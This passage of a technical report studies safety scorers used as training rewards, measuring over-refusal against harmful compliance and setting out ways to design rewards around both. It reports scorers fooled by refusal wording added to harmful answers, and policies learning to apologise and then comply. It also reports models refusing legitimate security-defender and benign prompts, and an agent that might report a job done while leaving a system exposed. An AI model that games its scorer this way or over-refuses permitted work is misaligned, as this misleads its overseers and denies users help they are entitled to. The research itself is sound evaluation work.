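Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from seven of the scorers, excluding the two Aegis2 ones. They froze each model and searched for the components (attention heads and neurons) that produced the flips but weren't needed for ordinary verdicts, using at most 300 flipped examples and 150 ordinary ones. They then permanently disabled those components. The mean flip rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuard's test set, and from 17.00% to 4.00% on BeaverTails, which they hadn't used in the search.

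The side effects were small. The five scorers that also classify whether a response is a refusal recognised 96.89% of genuine refusals, down from 98.88%. But the choice of components matters. Switching off only neurons in WildGuard eliminated the flips at the start of a response but reduced its F1 score for detecting harm (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 75.85 to 41.56. GuardReasoner-1B still had a flip rate of 11.70% after the standard treatment.

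#### What the flips imply for a policy

The study shows that the scorers give harmful responses undeserved credit for refusal wording. Feng and colleagues didn't test benign prompts or train a policy on any of these scorers. They also counted changed verdicts, not the points a refusal sentence adds, so their results don't give a value for the refusal bonus b.

If an apology is enough to pass the scorer, a policy might learn to apologise and then answer, even when the request is harmful, instead of learning to refuse everything. No experiment on these scorers shows which behaviour a policy would learn, so a builder who finds that apologies alone pass should expect either.

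### Judges that favour an apology

General-purpose language models that act as safety judges can have the same weakness. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 of them a response and a copy of it with an apology in front, and asked which was safer. The two are equally safe, so the right verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy more often than the original by 97 percentage points, GPT-4o by 83, and seven others by between 39 and 76. Command R Plus was nearly neutral, favouring the original by 2 points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, so a builder can't assume that a judge will favour apologies.

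The effect was weaker when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses then changed its win rate by at most 15 points, though the change exceeded 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. Larger judges weren't reliably more robust (Llama 3 scored 66 with 70 billion parameters and 48 with 8 billion), and neither were judges that agreed more often with people. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, so the individual figures are weak evidence about current judges.

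### Policies trained on a scorer alone

Evidence about benign prompts and trained policies comes from other scorers. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) trained four policies with GRPO, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the scorer. The reward was the distance between 0.5 and the scorer's estimated probability of harm, so it favoured any response the scorer confidently rated as safe or unsafe. The aim was to make unsafe responses easy for a filter to block. Of the 7,880 training prompts, 3,000 were ordinary benign instructions.

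The smallest policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, came to refuse almost everything. Its average helpfulness on benign prompts, as rated by GPT-4.1, fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The three larger policies, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, stayed about as helpful on those prompts or became slightly more helpful. Ball and Haupt attribute the small model's collapse to its limited capacity.

The reward advantage of refusing benign prompts must have been small in that run. Before training, Llama Guard 2 gave 99% of the small model's responses to benign prompts a probability of harm below 0.1 or above 0.9. Each of those responses received a reward above 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, so refusing could add less than 0.1. The collapse fits the earlier finding that GRPO can amplify a small advantage. But refusal may also have spread from the harmful and jailbreak prompts (ones written to trick a model into compliance),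 which made up most of the training set.

The choice of scorer also mattered. When Ball and Haupt trained the 7-billion-parameter policy on two weaker scorers, its helpfulness over all prompts fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma-2B and from 3.02 to 2.71 with a 125-million-parameter model from IBM. With Llama Guard 2, it rose slightly. These scores measure the policy and its filter together, and a blocked response gets the lowest helpfulness score, so the drops may reflect good answers the filter blocked as well as refusals.

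A low flip rate doesn't make a scorer safe to train on. In Qwen's safety-only experiment, training on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard led the model to refuse nearly all prompts. Yet Feng and colleagues found fairly low flip rates in the versions of Qwen3Guard on either side of it in size, 6% for the larger and 9% for the smaller.

### Why good answers get low scores

#### Too few harmless examples

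A scorer trained on few benign prompts with full answers may treat an alarming topic as evidence of harm. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how well several scorers classify prompts in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*. Llama Guard 3 classified 96.09% of harmful prompts correctly but only 57.08% of harmless ones. WildGuard classified 89.06% of harmful prompts and 91.67% of harmless ones correctly.

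That ranking reverses the one for refusal sentences, where WildGuard did worst and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was among the better scorers. The comparison is loose because classifying prompts is a different task from rating responses, but it suggests that a scorer can have either fault without the other and that a builder has to test for both.

Huang and colleagues found that heavy training on labelled examples made their scorer over-cautious. They then added a stage of reinforcement learning. When the harmless prompts in this stage resembled those from the first, the scorer earned a nearly perfect reward in training but became less accurate on harmless test prompts. To remedy this, they included harmless datasets that the scorer had not seen.

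According to Qwen, doubling the proportion of safe examples made the scorer more permissive on borderline cases. But the same report later attributes its strict models to extra safe examples and its loose ones to extra unsafe examples. These statements contradict each other, so a builder should measure the effect rather than rely on either.

#### Labels that belong to the prompt

Some datasets label a whole conversation as unsafe when only the user's request was harmful. If developers copy that label to the response, the scorer learns to rate the prompt, and every response to it gets roughly the same score. If developers then relabel only the refusals as safe, over-refusal can get worse, because the scorer learns that refusing is the only safe reply to an alarming prompt.

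Ghosh and colleagues faced this problem because their annotators had labelled whole dialogues. For each dialogue marked unsafe, a jury of three language models decided by majority vote whether the response itself was harmful. Training on the jury's labels made the scorer substantially better at rating responses. But the team had chosen the jury for its agreement with WildGuard, so the jury's labels could contain some of WildGuard's errors.

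Explicit rules can reintroduce over-scoring. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model record facts about each prompt and response, such as the topic and whether the user wants a method, and then applied fixed rules to reach a verdict. One rule labels any substantive answer to a how-to question on a sensitive topic "harmful compliance", and another labels a refusal of the same question a "justified refusal". Chemistry is one of the sensitive topics, so if the model filed a question about unblocking a drain with a chemical cleaner under chemistry, the rules would rank a careful, correct answer below a refusal.

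#### Unfinished text

Qwen points out that most open scorers learned from complete responses, although many service operators want a verdict while the policy is still writing. A refusal is recognisable from its first few words, but an answer about knives that opens with "First, hold the blade at" could turn out to be good or dangerous. A scorer that sees only the opening can reasonably rate the refusal higher, so the refusal's margin over a good answer may be much larger on openings than on finished responses. This is an inference from what the scorer can see, not an experimental result.

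The same thing can happen in training when developers cap response length. Ball and Haupt capped responses at 96 tokens, which is enough for a refusal but too short for many full answers.

### A paired test for a scorer

The test below extends two designs described above, the judges' comparison of near-identical responses and the inserted sentences. It compares responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't hide a preference for refusing.

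1. Collect benign prompts from the traffic the policy will face. Include plain ones and ones that sound dangerous, and leave out any topics the operator has banned.
2. Prepare three responses to each prompt: a full answer, a blunt refusal, and a safe redirection, which offers related help without refusal wording and without supplying what the user asked for. Have a person check that the full answers are correct and harmless.
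3. Score all three in the format the real system will use. If the scorer gives only a label, use its probability for that label where possible, as Ball and Haupt did. Otherwise, compare how often each kind of response passes.
4. Calculate the refusal margin for every prompt. Report its median, its highest values and the share of prompts on which the refusal wins, with plain and alarming prompts kept apart.
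5. Repeat the test on harmful prompts, with a harmful answer in place of the full one. Existing test sets such as WildGuard's already contain labelled harmful responses, so nobody has to write new ones.
6. Add a refusal sentence to the full and harmful answers, and a neutral sentence of similar length to another copy of each. Compare the changes in score.

The refusals used in the test should vary in length and style, and some should come from the policy, because it will produce similar ones in training. *Know Thy Judge* (2025), which tests how easily changes to a response mislead safety judges, uses a refusal-like passage several sentences long. If the scorer will rate unfinished text, the builder should also run the test on the first 20, 50 and 100 tokens of each response.

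A few dozen prompts can reveal a common fault. If 5% of benign prompts have a very large margin, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Estimating the share of such prompts takes a sample of several hundred. With 400 prompts and a true share of 10%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

#### An invented example

The scores below are invented and continue the earlier example, on the same open-ended scale. They are averages over five benign and five harmful prompts for three imaginary scorers.

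| Response | Sound scorer | Scorer with a refusal bonus | Scorer that misjudges answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt, full answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Benign prompt, blunt refusal | 0.99 | 1.49 | 0.99 |
| Benign prompt, safe redirection | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Harmful prompt, harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Harmful prompt, blunt refusal | 0.99 | 1.49 | 0.99 |
| **Benign refusal margin** | **0.09** | **0.59** | **0.59** |
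| **Full answer minus harmful answer** | **0.70** | **0.70** | **0.20** |

The two faulty scorers have the same benign margin but differ in the bottom row. The scorer with the bonus still separates good answers from harmful ones by 0.70, as the sound scorer does, while the third scorer separates them by only 0.20. They also differ on the redirection, which is as harmless as the refusal. The scorer with the bonus rates it 0.52 lower than the refusal, compared with 0.05 lower for the third scorer.

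The margins for individual prompts, also invented, differ just as clearly.

| Benign prompt | Margin with a refusal bonus | Margin with misjudged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Making soup | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Making a model volcano erupt | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Sharpening a kitchen knife | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Killing a Python process | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Killing a player in a video game | 0.63 | 0.96 |

With the constant bonus, the margins stay close together, but the misjudging scorer is nearly accurate on questions about soup and very poor on anything that mentions killing. Its average of 0.59 would mislead builders whether their users mostly ask about cooking or mostly write software.

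Scorers that return probabilities need one more step, which is to convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before comparing. A probability can't exceed 1, so a bonus barely raises a score that is already high. For example, a bonus of 2 in log-odds raises 0.50 to 0.88 but 0.95 only to 0.993. The builder still has to report the raw margin, because the policy is trained on that margin if the reward uses raw probabilities.

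Even a small scoring lead for a refusal can matter under GRPO, so it is also worth scoring several good answers to each prompt and checking how often the refusal outscores them all.

### Which data to add

Each test result points to a different gap in the scorer's training data. The recommendations in this table follow from the causes above, and only some have experimental support.

| Test result | Data to add |
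|---|---|
| Refusals score well above redirections, or a refusal sentence raises the score of a harmful answer | Harmful responses that contain refusal wording, labelled harmful, and varied safe redirections like those in Aegis2 |
| Full answers score low when the prompt sounds alarming | Benign prompts with alarming words and full answers, including sources the scorer has not seen |
| Full answers and harmful answers get similar scores on many topics | Labels for the response itself, with safe and harmful responses to the same prompt |
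| The margin is large only on unfinished text | Openings of good answers, harmful answers and refusals, labelled at the point where the text stops |
| Harmful answers score nearly as high as refusals | More harmful answers of the kinds that the scorer passed |

Qwen's method of pairing prompts is useful for the second row. Its team matched unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so the scorer wouldn't treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

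After adding data, the builder should rerun the whole test on new prompts. Extra safe examples can also make a scorer more lenient with harmful answers, and only the harmful half of the test would reveal this. Comparing the scorer with human labels is a separate check, and the later discussion of reward design covers the protocol Lee and colleagues used for Jev.

Better harm labels can bring the benign margin close to zero, but the scorer still rates a harmless answer no better than a needless refusal. Rao and colleagues therefore designed WildGuard to give a separate verdict on refusal, and Lyu and Rahmani's rules distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

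Even that distinction may not be enough. Lyu and Rahmani trained a policy on 465 pairs of responses ranked by their rules. It refused 84.98% of toxic prompts, but also 40.82% of benign prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

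## Measuring both errors: benign prompts refused and harmful prompts answered

A policy can avoid answering any harmful prompts by refusing every prompt, or avoid refusing any benign prompts by answering every prompt, but either way it makes the other error in every possible case. An operator therefore has to decide how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

### The threshold curve

Suppose a model scores how dangerous each prompt looks, and a service refuses every prompt that scores above a threshold. As the operator lowers the threshold, the service refuses more harmful prompts and more benign ones. Plotting the harmful refusal rate against the benign refusal rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at a very high threshold, where the service refuses nothing and both rates are 0%. It ends at refuse-always collapse, where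 the service refuses everything and both rates are 100%.

Signal detection theory, a statistical theory of yes-or-no decisions, describes a point on this curve with two numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) defines the sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the scores of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. If H is the harmful refusal rate and F the benign refusal rate, then:

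$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Both formulas assume that the scores of harmful and benign prompts follow bell curves of equal width. A lower c means the policy refuses more readily. A policy that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones has a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0.

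The table gives the harmful refusal rate that each of two imaginary models reaches for a given benign refusal rate.

| Benign refusal rate | Weaker model (d′ = 2) | Better model (d′ = 3.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 37% | 83% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the threshold moves a service up or down one column, reducing one error while increasing the other. Replacing the weaker model with the better one improves the tradeoff itself, so the service catches 95% of harmful prompts instead of 64% while still refusing 5% of benign ones. Both columns end at the same point because even a very accurate model refuses every prompt if its threshold is low enough.

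A quick check is to subtract the benign refusal rate from the harmful refusal rate. The difference is 90 percentage points for the policy with rates of 95% and 5%, and zero for a policy that refuses everything, answers everything or refuses at random. It can't replace d′, because it varies between points on the same curve. For the better model, it is 82 points at a benign refusal rate of 1% and 79 points at 20%.

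The two scorer faults described earlier affect the curve differently. A constant refusal bonus raises the log-odds of refusing by the same amount on every prompt, according to the KL formula. The prompts therefore keep their order from most to least often refused, and the policy moves along its curve towards the refuse-always end. A scorer that under-rates good answers to alarming questions changes the order and lowers the curve, and shifting the threshold cannot undo this.

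#### Stricter instructions mostly move the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested which of the two changes a system prompt produces. A system prompt is a standing instruction an operator places before the user's messages. They ran 13 models with 72 system prompts. Some prompts told the model to put safety first, and others told it to answer directly.

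The average c was 0.302 with the refusal-first prompts and 0.553 with the answer-first prompts, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. At the study's average d′ of about 2.37, the refusal-first value corresponds to refusing roughly 81% of harmful and 7% of benign prompts, and the answer-first value to refusing roughly 74% and 4%. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied from model to model. More detailed instructions also made the models more likely to refuse without reliably improving d′.

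Models differed from one another far more: d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three frontier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, too few to support a ranking. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the responses, and a human rater agreed with 72 of the 105 final labels that Gupta and Tanwisuth checked. An operator who tightens a system prompt should still expect mostly to trade one error for the other.

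### What each error costs

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts and 1% of them are harmful, which makes 100 harmful prompts and 9,900 benign ones.

| Policy | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Rates of 95% and 5% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 95% |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 1% |

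Refusing everything blocks five more harmful prompts than the middle policy, but also 9,405 more benign ones. Overall accuracy (last column) is a poor guide when harmful prompts are rare, since a policy with no safeguards scores highest. Even the middle policy is usually wrong when it refuses, because only 95 of its 590 refusals (16%) concern harmful prompts.

To choose between the policies, an operator has to compare the two errors on one scale. Let k be the cost of one harmful answer, counted in lost benign answers:

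$$\text{total cost} = k \times (\text{harmful prompts answered}) + (\text{benign prompts refused})$$

In a set of 100 harmful and 9,900 benign prompts, answering a harmful prompt does k times as much damage as refusing a benign one. If the operator can't tell the prompts apart, answering everything does as much damage as 100 × k benign refusals, while refusing everything causes 9,900 benign refusals. Refusing everything therefore does less damage only if k is above 99. In general, if a share p of the prompts is harmful, the break-even value of k is (1 − p)/p, which is 999 when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful.

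Telling harmful prompts from benign ones greatly reduces the total weighted error. At k = 99, answering everything and refusing everything both give a total of 9,900, while the policy that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones gives 990. Refusing everything has a lower total than that policy only when k exceeds 1,881.

Even then, the operator can do better by lowering the threshold. With the better model from the earlier table, a benign refusal rate of 20% lets through fewer than one harmful prompt in 100. At k = 2,000, the total loss is about 3,400, compared with 9,900 for refusing everything. As k grows, the best threshold moves gradually towards refusing everything, without a sudden jump. These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is least reliable at extreme thresholds, where there are few examples to test it.

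### Refusing a whole category of dangerous requests

Blanket refusal can be reasonable when the possible harm is severe. If one answer could help someone disable a hospital network, k may be in the millions, and no operator can test a policy thoroughly enough to show that it answers fewer than one in a million harmful prompts.

The share of harmful prompts may also be much higher in one category than across all traffic. If 20% of requests for working attack code are malicious, the break-even value of k falls from 99 to 4.

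Attackers can also retry a refused request. If a policy blocks 95% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 wordings of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A policy that refuses the entire category will refuse every attempt, provided it recognises the category each time.

OpenAI restricted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in this way. According to its September 2026 announcement, "GPT-6 Astra", the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme named Daybreak. Axios reported the same month, in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools", that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The restriction is not refuse-always collapse, because it deliberately blocks only part of one subject. Limiting access to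 approved users can also lower the share of harmful prompts among requests that reach the full system. If only one in 10,000 of those requests is malicious, the break-even value of k rises to 9,999.

#### What refusals cost security defenders

A ban on cybersecurity requests often does the most harm to people who protect systems, because they use the same vocabulary and tools as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused these defenders, using 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so each refusal was an error.

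Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Defensive task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side), but only 13.7% of the same tasks when Campbell and colleagues had those phrases removed. A model has some reason to distrust such claims, because an attacker can type them too. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) argues that the system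 around the model should handle authorisation, rather than text in the prompt. An access programme with identity checks is one way to do this.

The reported refusal rates are probably too high. The team detected refusals by matching phrases and counted vague or incomplete help as refusal. In a sample of 200 responses, phrase matching labelled 50% as refusals, while three human annotators labelled 35%. The overall rate of 12.2% can't be scaled down by the same proportion, because refusals made up a far larger share of the sample than of the full set. The models date from 2024, so the results don't establish how often 2026 models refuse defenders.

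The study has no figure for the attacks the refusals prevented, so it can't settle whether a ban prevents more harm than it causes. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can switch to models without safeguards, in which case a refusal prevents less harm than k suggests. This argument is weaker for a model more capable than any without safeguards. They also warn that an automated security agent may have no way to reword a refused request, and could leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done.

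### Whether safer models refuse more benign prompts

#### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a small test for both errors. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, in ten types that include words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. Most of its 200 unsafe prompts differ from a safe one by only a few words, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". *XSTest* includes the unsafe prompts because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

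Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model almost never refused a safe prompt, but it complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. A protective system prompt made it safer but raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

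Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful prompts and turn them into safe ones that still sounded harmful, then kept the 80,000 that a majority of three other models judged safe. They also made a hard set of about 1,000 benign prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, and a set of 600 toxic prompts.

Across 32 models, refusal rates on the hard set of benign prompts and the toxic set had a rank correlation of 0.89, so models that refused more toxic prompts nearly always refused more benign ones too. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. Refusals on the hard set fell from 57.4% in the first version to 12.7% in the third, but the third refused only 62% of toxic prompts. Adding a system prompt that asked for helpful and safe answers raised the third version's refusal rate by about 35 points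 on toxic prompts and 55 on benign ones. The same instruction worked better on Mistral Large, raising refusals by about 20 points on toxic prompts and 10 on benign ones.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and refusal rates on the hard set are inflated because Cui and colleagues selected its prompts for being refused. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set but 73% of the full set of 80,000 prompts. Some of those refusals may have been correct. In the paper's example, 1.8% of the prompts that survive filtering are toxic. At that rate, about 1,400 of the 80,000 would be toxic, and selecting for refusals could concentrate them in the hard set.

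#### Newer audits

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights on four benchmarks, collecting more than 7.1 million responses. It found almost no relationship between refusing benign prompts and giving unsafe answers to toxic ones (correlation −0.032). The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts with an unsafe answer |
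|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, a model developed for India, strongly affects the correlation because it does poorly on both tasks and refuses far more than any other model. Recalculating from the paper's individual OR-Bench results gives a correlation of about −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. Without Airavata, models that refused more benign prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers, although with so few models this could be chance.

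*aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation with more than 5,000 test results, also reports a modest trade-off. Its over-refusal score, which is higher for models that refuse fewer benign prompts, correlated at −0.39 with resistance to jailbreaks and −0.22 with safety alignment.

The audits also measure safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers. A model that corrects a toxic prompt's premise instead of refusing therefore does well only on the second measure.

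The threshold curve helps reconcile these findings. If every model had the same d′, their results would all lie on one curve and the two refusal rates would rise together. The correlation weakens if models differ in d′, because some can then do better than others on both errors. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two errors are effectively independent, but a comparison between models can't show that the trade-off disappears within a single model, where changing only the threshold still reduces one error and increases the other.

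#### Which error is harder to measure

Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to judge the responses. The over-refusal rates from the two judges correlated at 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, the judges put over-refusal at 8.61% and 8.71%, and harmful compliance at 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference. They disagreed mostly on responses with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

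The correlation may be low partly because many models have harmful compliance rates near zero, which leaves little variation for the judges to agree on. According to the paper, one author also checked 50 disputed responses by hand and agreed with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. These figures can't both be right if the judges disagreed on all 50, so this check doesn't show which judge is more reliable. One good judge may be enough for a builder to estimate the benign refusal rate, but estimating the harmful compliance rate calls for several judges and some human review.

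### How a combined score hides a large change

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, studied pruning, which here means removing whole layers from a model to make it smaller and faster. They removed seven of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, then briefly trained it further to restore lost abilities. Their planning method assigned none of this training to safety examples.

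| Measure on XSTest | Original model | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 97% | 50% |
| Benign prompts refused | 51% | 6% |
| Balanced score | 73% | 72% |
| d′ | 1.86 | 1.55 |
| c | −0.95 | 0.78 |

The balanced score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of benign prompts answered. It fell by one point, although the model went from refusing half the benign prompts to answering half the unsafe ones. Calculated here from the two rates, d′, which measures discrimination, fell modestly, while c, which measures the threshold, changed by a very large amount.

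Which version is better depends on how bad each error is. If these rates applied to the 10,000 prompts above, the original model would be better only if one harmful answer were worse than about 95 benign refusals. The break-even number would differ on real traffic, because XSTest's benign prompts all sound alarming and the models would refuse ordinary ones less often.

Other combined scores have the further weakness of depending on the mix of prompts in the test. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports both refusal rates and combines them in an F1 score, which averages the share of harmful prompts refused with the share of refusals that were correct. A policy that refused everything would score 0.95 out of 1 on Qwen's mostly harmful test set, but only 0.02 on the 10,000 prompts of which 1% are harmful.

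### Choosing test prompts and reporting the results

A test for refuse-always collapse needs plainly benign prompts, benign prompts with alarming wording, and harmful prompts, and it should report the refusal rate for each group separately. The invented results below show how to interpret the three rates together.

| Plainly benign | Benign but alarming | Harmful | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
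| 1% | 4% | 96% | The policy tells prompts apart well |
| 1% | 55% | 98% | Over-refusal |
| 97% | 99% | 100% | Refuse-always collapse |
| 0% | 2% | 45% | Too permissive |
| 30% | 31% | 30% | Refusals have little to do with the prompt |

Plain prompts should come from the tasks that users bring to the service, such as recipes, homework and spreadsheet formulas. Even a few hundred are informative. If a policy refuses none of 300, its true refusal rate on such prompts is very likely below 1%.

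The measured refusal rate depends strongly on which alarming-sounding benign prompts are used. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected benign prompts close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse, and found much higher average refusal rates on these than on ordinary OR-Bench prompts. Older tests can also become too easy. Cui and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. A builder should therefore name the test set beside every rate and add prompts from people with good reasons to discuss dangerous subjects, such as nurses or security staff.

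Some of the harmful prompts should differ from a benign prompt by only a few words, as in XSTest, because a policy that reacts to words alone will treat both versions the same way.

To estimate the benign refusal rate for real traffic, the builder has to weight plain and alarming benign prompts by how common each is. If a policy refuses 0.5% of plain prompts and 30% of alarming ones, and alarming prompts make up 5% of benign traffic, the overall rate is about 2%. A test with equal numbers of each would give about 15%.

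The two errors also need different detectors. A harm classifier rates even a needless refusal as safe, so *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 only to detect harmful answers and uses phrase matching to detect over-refusal.

Phrase matching is an easy way to find refusals, but its errors depend on which phrases are chosen. It counted too many refusals in the defender study and slightly too few in the pruning study, where it agreed with a human on 92% of 240 responses. The builder should check a sample from each group by hand and record partial refusals separately, as Röttger and colleagues did. A benign user loses much less from a reply that declines and then answers than from a plain refusal, but the same kind of reply to a harmful prompt may be as dangerous as full compliance.

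## Building a training reward that does not pay for constant refusal

If the reward measures only safety, no answer scores higher than a refusal, so training has to encourage answering in some other way. A builder can score helpfulness, penalise refusals of harmless prompts, change the mix of training prompts, or reward responses for how well they deal with the request. In the experiments below, policies trained in these ways usually still answered plain requests, but several refused a large share of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

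### Weighing safety against helpfulness

The simplest correction is to add a helpfulness score, h, to the safety score, s:

$$r = w\,s + (1-w)\,h$$

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. In the running example about knives, a refusal of the benign question leads the good answer by 0.09 on safety and trails it by 0.70 on helpfulness. On the harmful question, the refusal leads by 0.79 on safety and again trails by 0.70, because a helpfulness scorer may find harmful instructions very helpful. The reward favours the right response to both questions when:

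$$0.09\,w < 0.70\,(1-w) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.79\,w > 0.70\,(1-w)$$

The benign question requires w below 0.886, and the harmful one requires w above 0.470. Near the middle, at about 0.61, each right response leads by a little over 0.2. In general, if g is the answer's lead in helpfulness and m is the refusal margin, the usable weights are:

$$\frac{g}{g+m_{\text{harmful}}} < w < \frac{g}{g+m_{\text{benign}}}$$

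The table applies this formula to the scorer faults described earlier.

| Scorer | Benign margin | Harmful margin | Weights that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.470–0.886 |
| Adds 0.5 to every refusal | 0.59 | 1.29 | 0.352–0.543 |
| Adds 1 to every refusal | 1.09 | 1.79 | 0.281–0.391 |
| Gives the benign answer 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.470–0.543 |
| Gives the benign answer 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.79 | None |

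A refusal bonus lowers the usable weights and narrows their range. A builder who chose a weight of 0.61 on the assumption that the scorer was sound would train a policy to refuse benign prompts if the scorer had a bonus of 0.5. But a constant bonus raises both margins equally, so it can never close the range. Even with a bonus of 5, weights from 0.108 to 0.121 remain usable. A builder who has measured the bonus can also subtract it.

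In the last row, the scorer assigns 0.20 both to a good answer about sharpening a knife and to instructions for getting a knife past airport security. The two answers now have the same two scores, so no weight can train the policy to give one and avoid the other.

An average margin can hide this problem. With the scorer that has the 0.5 bonus, any weight from 0.352 to 0.526 works for all five benign prompts from the paired test. With the scorer that misjudges answers, the policy answers the soup question at weights below 0.875, but it answers the question about killing a Python process only below 0.424 and the one about killing a player in a game only below 0.422. Refusing the harmful prompt takes a weight above 0.470, at which the policy also refuses both questions about killing.

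Another scorer can sometimes supply the missing information. Suppose the helpfulness scorer learned from people who disliked harmful instructions, and it scores those instructions 0.30 instead of 0.80. The usable weights in the last row then run from 0.202 to 0.470. Changing the weight can offset a constant bonus, but restoring lost discrimination requires a better scorer or a second source of information. All these limits come from invented scores, not an experiment.

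#### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying safety by helpfulness favors answering the benign prompt in the running example, where the answer receives a reward of 0.72 and the refusal only 0.099. A refusal bonus would have to exceed 6.2 to reverse that order. On the harmful prompt, however, the instructions receive 0.16 and the refusal again receives 0.099, so training on the product would teach the policy to comply.

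Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores ranks a safe response above harmful instructions only if the safety scorer rates those instructions below about 0.12, or if the policy can produce a better response than a bare refusal. A redirection with a safety score of 0.97 and a helpfulness score of 0.30 would score 0.29, higher than both the bare refusal and the harmful instructions. A builder who multiplies the two scores therefore needs a safety scorer that rates harmful content close to zero.

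### Making the reward depend on the kind of prompt

Developers usually know which of their training prompts are harmful, so they can reward refusals of those prompts and penalise refusals of the others. Wen and colleagues do this in MAGIC, which trains two models against each other. The attacker rewrites prompts to make them deceptive, and the defender, which is the policy, responds to the rewritten prompts.

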